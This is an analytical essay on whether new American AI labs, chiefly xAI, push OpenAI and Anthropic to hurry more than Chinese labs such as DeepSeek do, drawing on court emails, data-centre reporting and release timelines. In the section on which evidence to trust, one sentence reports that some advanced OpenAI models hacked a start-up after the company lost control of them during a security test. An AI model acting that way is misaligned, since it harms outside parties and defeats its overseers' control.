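# New US entrants and the pace of the frontier AI race

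## The US labs before xAI, and how to tell whether a rival adds pressure

The most capable AI models come from a small number of companies, most of them American and several of them Chinese. At the start of 2023, the three leading American companies were OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT in November 2022; Google, which also owned the London research company DeepMind; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started. Since then, Elon Musk has founded xAI, Meta has rebuilt its AI effort around a "superintelligence" lab, and investors have put billions of dollars into dozens of research startups. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have meanwhile come close to the American leaders. The new American competitors may do more to hurry those leaders than the Chinese companies do, though politicians in Washington tend to cite the Chinese companies when they explain why American ones must hurry.

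In this comparison, a frontier lab is a company that trains models among the most capable in the world, or has the means and the stated aim to do so. An incumbent is a US lab already at the frontier when a newcomer arrives. In 2023, the incumbents were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An entrant is a company that joins the race, or rejoins it with a much larger effort, as Meta did in 2025.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic became rivals

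OpenAI began as a new entrant. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that if so, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In December 2015 Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.

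Rivals even influenced OpenAI's funding announcement. The founders had planned on $100 million, but Musk wanted to say $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The worry about Google persisted. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, The Verge) lists a December 2016 email in which Musk complained that DeepMind was moving very fast, that OpenAI lacked urgency, and that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. He resigned as co-chair the next month. In March 2019, according to a timeline OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, the nonprofit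 set up a capped-profit company, which let it take investors' money.

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The Indian Express reports that he left in 2020 over differences about safety and started Anthropic a year later with his sister Daniela and a group of former colleagues. So Anthropic's founders did not want to leave AI to OpenAI, just as OpenAI's founders had not wanted to leave it to Google. Musk made a similar move in July 2023, when he announced xAI after years of public warnings about AI. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) covers both the launch and those warnings.

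In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), published on 23 July, Musk told the editor Zanny Minton Beddoes that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to a near-monopoly at Google, that Anthropic had then spun out of OpenAI, and that Anthropic now led the field. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he conceded, though he said he had not intended this. He added that since every option seemed to lead to acceleration, one could either be sad about it or join in.

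Musk's admission deserves some weight, though less than it first seems. It fits awkwardly with his stance in court three months earlier, when he presented himself as the man who started OpenAI to keep AI safe. But it also suits him, because if everything speeds AI up, he needs no special excuse for xAI. It is also a guess about what would have happened without OpenAI, which Musk can't know any better than anyone else. Altman's premise in 2015 was that someone would build the technology anyway. If he was right, OpenAI changed who built it but perhaps had little effect on when.

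In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI whom Musk had since hired to Tesla, wrote that a lab that kept publishing but could not compete with Google might be "making things worse", since Google could copy each advance and apply it at scale (Field lists this email too). OpenAI also benefited from Google's publishing. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Copying like this speeds up the whole field without making any lab hurry, so faster progress after a new lab arrives does not by itself show that the lab put pressure on the others.

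### Racing pressure, and a test for it

Racing pressure is the part of a lab's haste that would not exist without a given rival. Haste can mean earlier releases, more spending or less testing. The definition is strict because labs also have many reasons of their own to hurry.

Two messages Sutskever sent in the summer of 2017, both among those OpenAI published, show that a lab can want more computing power both for its own research and to match a rival. In June he asked for ten times as many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) within one or two months, because experiments on a bot for the video game Dota 2 had outgrown the ones OpenAI had. OpenAI would have needed those chips even if Google had never existed. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, but he also estimated Google's stock (around 100,000 at its Google Brain group alone) and hoped for custom hardware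 that would put OpenAI on nearly equal footing with Google. Only the wish to match Google is racing pressure, and nobody can now tell how much of the July request came from that wish and how much from the Dota team's needs.

Under a workable test, therefore, a rival counts as a cause when a lab changes a release date, budget, pay scale or safety rule because of it. Such changes are smaller and easier to find, since researchers can compare what the lab did or planned before and after, and sometimes there is a written reason.

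The clearest early case is about pay, because the rival, the reason and the size of the raise are all documented. On 11 December 2015, hours before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Brockman's notes from the following February, OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each, and the day after the launch it added $100,000 to every salary and asked people to promise to ignore counteroffers. Altman was acting on a rumour, but the test allows for that because a lab can only respond to what it believes about its rivals.

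### Four ways a rival can press a lab

A rival adds pressure most directly by competing for researchers. When Brockman described OpenAI's hiring problem in February 2016, he listed what other companies were paying: a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab to one co-founder, $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock at Google for a scientist OpenAI wanted, and $550,000 in cash at Apple. Musk replied that OpenAI had to offer more or DeepMind would whip them. The list included no Chinese companies. A researcher in San Francisco would usually have to move to China to accept a Chinese lab's offer, but might be able to join another American lab without leaving the city. Labs raise everyone's pay when they expect people to accept outside offers, so a domestic rival puts much more pressure on pay than a Chinese one.

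Labs also compete for chips, electricity and the money to pay for both. Musk told The Economist that outside China, manufacturers now make AI chips faster than new electricity comes online to run them, while China is short of chips because the United States bars the export of the latest ones. He runs data centres and has his own interests in the matter, but if he is roughly right, Chinese labs add little to this competition, because they cannot buy the newest chips and do not need grid connections in Tennessee or Texas. If the United States loosened its export rules, Chinese labs would bid for the same chips as American ones. If Chinese factories became able to make comparable chips, which Musk thinks is closer than most people realise, Chinese labs would grow stronger without raising the price of anything an American lab buys. The effect on investment is less clear. An American startup seeks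 money from the same funds as OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese lab mostly does not, though a cheap and impressive Chinese model can change what those funds believe about the money they have already spent.

The Chinese labs compete for customers on much more equal terms. Arbel and Tokson point out that users care about cost, speed and reliability as well as how smart a model is, and that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese developers to become efficient. In July 2026 Musk judged that Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was getting quite close to Fable, Anthropic's leading model at the time. A business can switch to Kimi K3 as it would to an American model, as long as the law allows. But The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that some officials in the Trump administration want to ban American companies from using Chinese models.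 Musk thinks a ban would achieve little, because it would close part of the US market to Chinese labs but leave the rest of the world open.

The remaining channel is precedent. If one lab releases a powerful model after two weeks of testing and suffers no consequences, a rival that spends two months has to explain the delay to its staff and investors. Precedent can also slow labs down. In the same interview, Musk proposed that the leading labs, including Chinese ones, give one another a week or two with each new model before release. An American executive can dismiss a Chinese lab's bad example because that lab answers to different regulators and courts, but an American rival under the same laws is harder to dismiss. China influences testing more through political argument than by example. Arbel and Tokson collect cases in which senators, lobbyists and members of the administration cite the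 race with China as a reason to regulate American labs lightly, and they worry that the race gives labs "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Such arguments can lower the standard for testing even if no lab has looked at how DeepSeek tests its models.

In principle, an American entrant can exert pressure through all four channels. A Chinese lab can use the customer channel fully, the precedent channel mostly through politics, and the other two hardly at all. But the number of channels doesn't determine the total pressure, since very strong competition for customers could outweigh weak pressure through three other channels. Formal models of technology races address the related question of how one more competitor affects everyone's caution. We need to look at the historical record to see which rivals have changed what labs do.

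### Which evidence to trust

Internal documents and sworn testimony are the best evidence of competitive pressure. A note to a colleague about why the company should spend money is unlikely to be written for public relations. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott 2019) is an email that Microsoft's chief technology officer sent in June 2019 to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. Scott wrote that he had dismissed the AI labs while they were competing at games, but had become "very, very worried" when he looked at the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, even with Google's template to work from. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief the same day, commenting that it explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) treats the exchange as what set off Microsoft's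 investment in AI. Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal, so the email may not have been the trigger, but it documents that fear of an American rival was his reason for spending the money.

Musk's testimony about why OpenAI was founded is weaker evidence than the emails from the time, especially since he had a stake in the case. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he told the court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*. Both remarks match the emails in making Google the reason for OpenAI. They fit less well on whose idea it was, since the surviving correspondence starts with a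 proposal from Altman. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Musk argued for keeping AI away from people who want to make money on it and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, so the jury never settled whose story was right.

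This evidence is the best available, but it is biased toward domestic rivals. The OpenAI founders' emails are public because one American sued another, and Scott's message to Nadella also came out as a court exhibit. No comparable case has made public how American labs talk about Chinese ones, so domestic rivals will tend to look better documented than foreign ones, regardless of which add more pressure. The founders' published emails do mention China once. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and answered that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit only until the end of 2017 and from 2018 be a for-profit working on both research and hardware. In that exchange Musk feared theft more than losing a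 race, and "another" implies that he already had other reasons to change course.

Public statements are weaker evidence that a rival adds pressure. Executives tailor them to their audience, and naming China as a rival is useful when that audience is Congress. A lab may have equally good reasons not to mention a nearby competitor that is hiring away its staff. A public statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when a dated change in budget or policy follows it.

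Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a rival has added pressure. A lab that releases a model two days after a competitor may have set the date long before. Musk's plan for labs to test one another's models shows how easily dates can mislead. He described it in an interview that, MyJoyOnline reports, he recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up after the company lost control of them during a security test. In the interview, he traces the idea to a conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, before Hassabis published a proposal of his own. OpenAI made its disclosure on Tuesday 21 July 2026 and The Economist published Musk's plan that Thursday, so anyone comparing only those two dates would conclude that the hack had prompted the plan.

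## xAI and its supercomputers, 2023 to 2026

### The founding of xAI

Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, trace xAI to X.AI, a business that Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated in Nevada in March 2023. That month Musk also signed an open letter asking developers to pause training powerful AI models. In April the Financial Times reported that he was talking to Tesla and SpaceX investors about funding an AI startup and had already acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for it. He announced the company on 12 July, with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe".

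Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member and co-founder of the AI startup Inflection AI, said he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who signed a call for a six-month pause while speeding up their own effort. The dates support his suspicion, though Musk had been warning about AI since long before the letter. In 2017, Pastis recalls, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and tweeted that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. But in May 2023 he also told CNBC that he had been a "huge idiot" about leaving OpenAI before it took off. Fear of AI and annoyance at having lost OpenAI could each have led him to start a lab, and nothing he said that year shows which mattered more.

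The company's website listed twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. One of the best known was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. It was then the most-cited paper in AI. xAI first affected its rivals by hiring their staff, mostly from Google. These were few departures for a company of Google's size, and xAI did not yet have a model or data centre that could threaten its competitors.

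### How xAI built Colossus

A year later xAI was still behind. Despite its headline, Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* (2024) called xAI's chatbot, Grok, mediocre next to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Musk tried to close the gap by getting more chips running sooner than anyone else. He wrote on X that being faster than any other AI company "is the only way to catch up".

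Building a supercomputer quickly matters because of how labs train large models. A lab splits the work among thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange their results constantly, and this is much easier when they all sit on one network at one site. The size of a lab's largest cluster therefore roughly limits how big a model it can train in a few months. Chips also become less competitive as Nvidia releases better ones, so a lab gains much more from a large cluster if it switches it on before its rivals do. A lab that has 100,000 GPUs running a year before them gets a year of larger training runs, which can partly make up for a late start in research.

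According to The Jakarta Post's *Musk plans largest ever supercomputer for xAI startup* (2024), Musk told investors in May 2024 that he wanted 100,000 Nvidia chips running by autumn 2025, in a cluster at least four times the size of the largest then existing. He had also been talking to the cloud company Oracle and a small developer called Crusoe about a site for xAI in Abilene, Texas. Siegler, in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, supposes that Musk did not want to wait for the site, which would not open until about mid-2025. Musk dropped Oracle and built in Memphis, Tennessee, instead.

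Musk saved time in three ways. xAI converted a former home-appliance factory instead of constructing a new building. Musk also refused to wait for a full grid connection. According to Semafor, he brought in 20 gas turbines without applying for permits, and probably reckoned that he would have grid power by the time anyone shut them down. For chips, Siegler explains, xAI turned to the server makers Dell and Supermicro and installed the Nvidia models they could deliver, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was not fully ready.

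xAI announced the data centre, which it named Colossus, in September 2024, and put the construction time at 122 days. (Semafor has 121.) That looks like a year ahead of schedule, but the comparison flatters xAI a little. Counting 122 days back from early September gives a start in early May, so work in Memphis had probably begun around the time Musk gave investors the 2025 date. He may have given them a cautious date, or the timetable for Abilene.

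It is also unclear how much of Colossus worked when it was announced in September 2024. Musk said all 100,000 GPUs were operational, but Semafor thought the power supply alone probably made that impossible. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted about 230,000 GPUs at the site a year later and called it the largest single cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google, which can train one model across several data centres. They write that xAI built it "from scratch", although xAI converted an existing factory.

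### The alarm among rivals

*How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals*, by Anissa Gardizy of The Information, is the main account of how competitors reacted. Gardizy reported that the speed of construction had caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at OpenAI and other rivals. A propeller plane flew over the Memphis building several times while its passengers photographed the turbines and looked for clues to how xAI was cooling the facility, according to a person with direct knowledge of the flight. The Information had seen the photographs.

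The passengers worked for "a data center competitor", which Gardizy did not name. Her newsletter for The Information the same day listed the flight among the tactics of "OpenAI and other artificial intelligence developers" scrambling to keep up with xAI. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had sent the plane, but the longer article does not support that. A company that builds data centres for others would have its own reasons to learn how Musk had built his so quickly.

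Semafor, citing The Information, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was worried and believed Musk could soon have access to more compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) than OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was then OpenAI's biggest backer and supplied its servers. Altman had been pressing for more servers than he was getting, and the two companies' relationship had been tense for months. This account comes from reporters' sources, not a document. It still fits the test for racing pressure better than general talk of a scramble, because it describes Altman's belief about a particular rival and a resource he could try to get more of.

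Gardizy's newsletter also described growing concern that other large data-centre projects would suffer mistakes and missed deadlines. If companies were promising unrealistic dates because xAI had made such dates look normal, that would also be racing pressure. But she attributed the difficulty mainly to the work itself, because developers were building clusters of unprecedented size around chips that needed several times more power than older ones.

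### Whether Colossus led to Stargate

In January 2025 Altman joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $100 billion venture with Oracle and others to build data centres for OpenAI. The idea predated Colossus. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Siegler, Microsoft and OpenAI began planning ever-larger supercomputers in 2023, after ChatGPT's success. They discussed one, which OpenAI already called Stargate, that would cost about $100 billion, contain millions of AI chips and be ready around 2030.

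Three people who worked on the deal told The Information that when Musk walked away from the Abilene site, Altman "pounced", and Oracle and Crusoe began developing it for OpenAI instead. Abilene became the start of the new Stargate.

The dates suggest that Colossus was not why OpenAI first took the Abilene site. Oracle started work there for OpenAI in June 2024, and Siegler puts xAI's exit in July. By either date, nobody could know whether the Memphis project would succeed. A few weeks after xAI announced Colossus, Siegler wrote that OpenAI was "clearly scrambling to respond" and wanted to lease the whole Abilene site, with a target of several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Colossus may well have made OpenAI want a bigger site, but the evidence for this is the order of events and a commentator's reading of them.

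OpenAI also had reasons that did not depend on xAI. In *Behind the OpenAI-Oracle Pact, an Elon Musk Threat Loomed*, Aaron Holmes and colleagues at The Information wrote that Altman had two problems at the end of 2024. Microsoft was not giving him enough servers to stay ahead of rival developers, and Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had become close to Trump, the incoming president. Microsoft was debating how much money to commit to such projects, according to the reporting Siegler discusses. Oracle gave Altman another source of servers, and the announcement put him next to Trump.

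The "threat" in that headline was Musk's lawsuit and political access at least as much as his data centre. If Altman hurried the announcement to gain cover in Washington, he was reacting to a domestic rival, but Musk could have caused that haste without owning any GPUs. A new competitor can also slow an established lab down. TechRepublic's *Musk Tried to Torpedo OpenAI UAE Deal Unless His Company Was Included* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Musk later tried, in May 2025, to block a large OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi unless the deal also included xAI.

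### What OpenAI's leaders wrote about xAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, made many internal messages public, but they are little help in settling this. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes each of the exhibits released on 29 and 30 April, and no OpenAI leader writes about xAI in any of them. The rival they repeatedly discuss is Google's DeepMind. The last private exchange in those two batches is a group text from May 2023, in which Musk arranged for his lawyer to inspect OpenAI's documents because he worried that Microsoft would gain control of OpenAI's most advanced AI. Birchall, who had incorporated X.AI with Musk two months earlier, was also in that conversation.

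GeekWire used more than 200 court documents to trace years of bargaining between OpenAI and Microsoft over servers. In 2017, for instance, Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request for computing power for its Dota 2 project because Microsoft would have lost too much money on the deal. In GeekWire's account, Microsoft was manoeuvring against its competitors Google and Amazon.

This does not show that OpenAI ignored xAI. The case was about promises from OpenAI's early years, so the lawyers had little use for messages from 2024. GeekWire also notes that it read a partial record, selected by Musk's side to support his claims, and his lawyers had no reason to remind a jury that he ran a competitor.

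OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit a case of sour grapes aimed at undercutting its growth and bolstering xAI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), its lawyers argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plans and sued only once OpenAI was becoming a formidable competitor to his own company. This argument required the jury to believe that Musk feared OpenAI. On the witness stand, Musk played xAI down, testifying that it would probably not be the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). That testimony suited Musk because the defence had accused him of suing to help his own lab.

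### Colossus 2

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis for a second data centre. By 22 August Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 cooling units there. They estimated the capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

The count comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, and is probably sound. But cooling equipment is only part of a data centre, and SemiAnalysis itself points out that GPUs start running some time after a site is ready for them. In September 2025, when SemiAnalysis wrote, xAI still had to raise the money for most of the chips. xAI had also started with an existing building again. The comparison shows that xAI was very quick at getting a site ready, but it is weaker evidence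 of how much sooner xAI could train a model.

Ontiveros and colleagues saw no substation or turbines at Colossus 2 because xAI had put the power supply in another state. After objections to its turbines in Memphis, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. New power lines carry the electricity to Memphis. xAI rents many of the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and by September 2025 it accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book, or about 1,140 megawatts. Other developers that need power quickly also want rented turbines, so xAI, a new American lab, was competing for equipment its American rivals could also use.

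Even so, xAI did not have the most compute. SemiAnalysis expected Colossus 2 to put it ahead of Meta and Anthropic in single-cluster training capacity, but OpenAI would stay well ahead in total compute, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all building gigawatt-scale clusters, and their partners included some of the richest companies in the world.

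xAI had no such partner, and Colossus 2 would cost tens of billions of dollars. Ontiveros and colleagues found almost no meaningful revenue from outside Musk's companies. Most of what xAI earned came from X, the social network that Musk had merged with it, which they described as money going from his right pocket to his left. They expected him to turn to investors in the Middle East, to Tesla or to loans against his own shares.

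### SpaceX and the lease to Anthropic

In February 2026 Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX, his rocket company. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg judged xAI's results until then as mixed, since scandals over Grok's antisemitic replies and sexualised images had overshadowed its technical progress. The merger gave xAI a parent with a large business, and SpaceX was also preparing to go public.

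Three months later SpaceX rented the first Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. The company had to impose usage limits, which annoyed its customers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1 within a month, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI kept Colossus 2. Neither company disclosed the price, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

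Earlier that year Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After the deal he wrote that he had spent time with its team and that nobody had set off his "evil detector". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) collects Musk's posts on the subject. Musk said he could lease the site because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. He also reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison, a software developer, assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

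Outsiders disagreed about what the lease meant for xAI. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who called it "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", reasoning that a lab that wants to stay at the frontier does not give away capacity. The Tech Capital (2026) cites estimates that use of Grok had fallen significantly since the scandal over inappropriate images, so xAI may have had GPUs to spare. A programme by The Information discussed whether Musk was moving into renting out data centres. Mollick's argument would be stronger if xAI had leased out its best machines, but it kept the newer site.

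The effect on Anthropic ran counter to the usual worry about new competitors. xAI had spent two years buying chips and power that other labs also wanted, then handed a large share of them to Anthropic when it was short. Anthropic raised its usage limits at once. This made Anthropic faster without putting it under pressure from xAI. If this put pressure on any lab, it was OpenAI, which now faced a better-supplied Anthropic.

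### Cursor and OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI's clearest documented reaction to Musk concerned Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that ran on models from several labs, including OpenAI. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would use its technology within its terms of service.

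The deadline passed without a cutoff. OpenAI extended access temporarily, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, by then called Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the GPT-6 family, including the more capable Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI got stronger protections in return, governing how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI was worried about distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Cursor would have given Musk's engineers many answers from OpenAI's best models.

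The evidence for this episode includes a written notice, a date and a named rival, and no one has evidence that specific for Stargate. But the episode did not lead OpenAI to release anything earlier, spend more or test less. OpenAI tried to protect its technology from a competitor, then settled for contract terms and a paying customer.

### Grok's standing and what xAI changed

When xAI announced Colossus, Musk said he would use it to train Grok 3, which he promised would be the world's most powerful chatbot by December 2024. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 followed in July. Two months later, Ontiveros and colleagues still placed xAI "squarely in the frontier-AI race". But according to The Decoder's summary of their report, Grok 4 cost developers about as much as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and performed worse, especially at coding, and few businesses had adopted it.

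Grok came closer to the leading models in 2026. Grok 4.5 became publicly available on 9 July after a test phase, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) had announced the day before. Grok 4.6 followed in August and scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described this as new pressure on the two leaders, partly because of Grok's price. It also quoted a portfolio manager, John Belton, who would not say that Musk had caught up, and noted that the leading labs had more capable unreleased models.

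Musk predicted then that Grok 4.7, due within a month, would "exceed all current models". By 10 November he was saying that the still unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reports that he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, and that Anthropic had released two newer models the day before. Because his forecasts about Grok have often been too optimistic, his admission about Grok 4.8 is more credible than his prediction about Grok 5.

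xAI had some success with users that autumn. Musk said that Grok Bot, an AI agent that can carry out errands such as phone calls to businesses, was growing faster than any product he had ever seen. But on 1 November he explained new limits on its use by saying that the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026). Building data centres quickly had not made it cheap to run a popular product in them.

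This evidence supports the view that xAI affected the race to build data centres more than the race to build models. Reporters found that some rivals were anxious about xAI's Memphis project and that one chief executive feared Musk would soon have more compute than he did. Comparable accounts of a lab hurrying a model because of Grok are hard to find. Grok trailed the leaders for most of the period, and by the time it drew close, OpenAI and Anthropic were already releasing new models every few months and watching each other.

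Still, OpenAI and Anthropic would have built a great deal without xAI. OpenAI wanted a $100 billion supercomputer before Colossus existed, and it took over Abilene before Colossus was finished. Anthropic ran short of compute because of demand from its own customers. Musk showed that a lab could have a very large cluster running in months if it accepted an old factory, rented turbines and a fight over permits. That gave Altman a better argument when he asked a supplier why his own cluster would take until the following year, though no published message shows him making it.

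## DeepSeek in January 2025 and the pressure from Chinese labs since

### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model at the end of December 2024 and its R1 model in the week of 20 January 2025, the same week Altman announced Stargate. Both were open-weight models, meaning DeepSeek published their trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

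Like earlier language models, V3 was trained mostly on huge amounts of text. To make R1, DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers and gets better at reasoning through them step by step. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called V3 the real innovation, because DeepSeek's engineers had found new ways to save memory and use only part of the model at a time. He thought R1 essentially replicated o1, and suspected it got more attention because users could read its reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden.

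DeepSeek's paper put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. The company's app became the most popular free app in Apple's store the weekend after R1 came out, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, and Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across US technology stocks at $1 trillion. Nvidia's value depended on the belief that frontier models need enormous numbers of its chips, and if $6 million was enough to train one, its customers had ordered far too many.

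The $6 million covered one training run and left out the research behind the model, the failed attempts and the price of the chips. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, which would be between a third and a half as many chips as xAI had in Colossus. People also made a lopsided comparison between DeepSeek's single run and the billions that US companies spend in total. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

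Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of four each year. V3 came about a year after the American models it resembled, and he estimated that its lower quality accounted for another factor of two, so a training cost eight times lower would have been on trend. That conclusion depends heavily on the factor of four. A 2020 paper by his team had suggested a factor of 1.68 a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, a cost about 3.4 times lower would have been normal, and DeepSeek would look more impressive. Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, which is plausible, but he was also defending his company against a cheaper competitor.

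He found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. When training gets cheaper, he wrote, labs spend the same money or more and get a smarter model. The labs' later building fits his account. By September 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all building gigawatt-scale clusters. For a few days, though, DeepSeek made investors doubt that the clusters were worth paying for, which threatened to slow its American rivals.

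### How OpenAI and Anthropic reacted

Altman responded on X on the night of 27 January. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and added, "we will pull up some releases." Heads of labs rarely say publicly that a rival has changed their release dates. According to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, he said in his next post that OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its research roadmap.

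BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that Altman meant o3, the successor to o1 that OpenAI had already unveiled. The research organisation Epoch AI dates o3's first publication to 20 December 2024, the release of its smaller version, o3-mini, to 31 January 2025, and the release of the full model to 16 April. o3-mini therefore came out four days after Altman's post, but he had written on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that OpenAI planned to ship it in about two weeks. It arrived exactly two weeks later. Its release date therefore does not meet the test for racing pressure, which is whether a lab changed a date, budget or rule because of a rival.

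DeepSeek is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's decision to offer o3-mini to free ChatGPT users. Altman announced the decision on 23 January, a few days after DeepSeek began offering a comparable model, R1, for free. He did not cite DeepSeek as the reason, and OpenAI may have been planning it anyway. If R1 did prompt the decision, it changed what OpenAI charged for o3-mini but had no visible effect on when OpenAI released it.

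OpenAI also changed its position on open weights. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, though this was not its top priority. In August it published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. Meta had been publishing strong open-weight models for years without OpenAI doing the same, so DeepSeek probably influenced the decision. But gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best models, and publishing it did not speed up the next frontier model.

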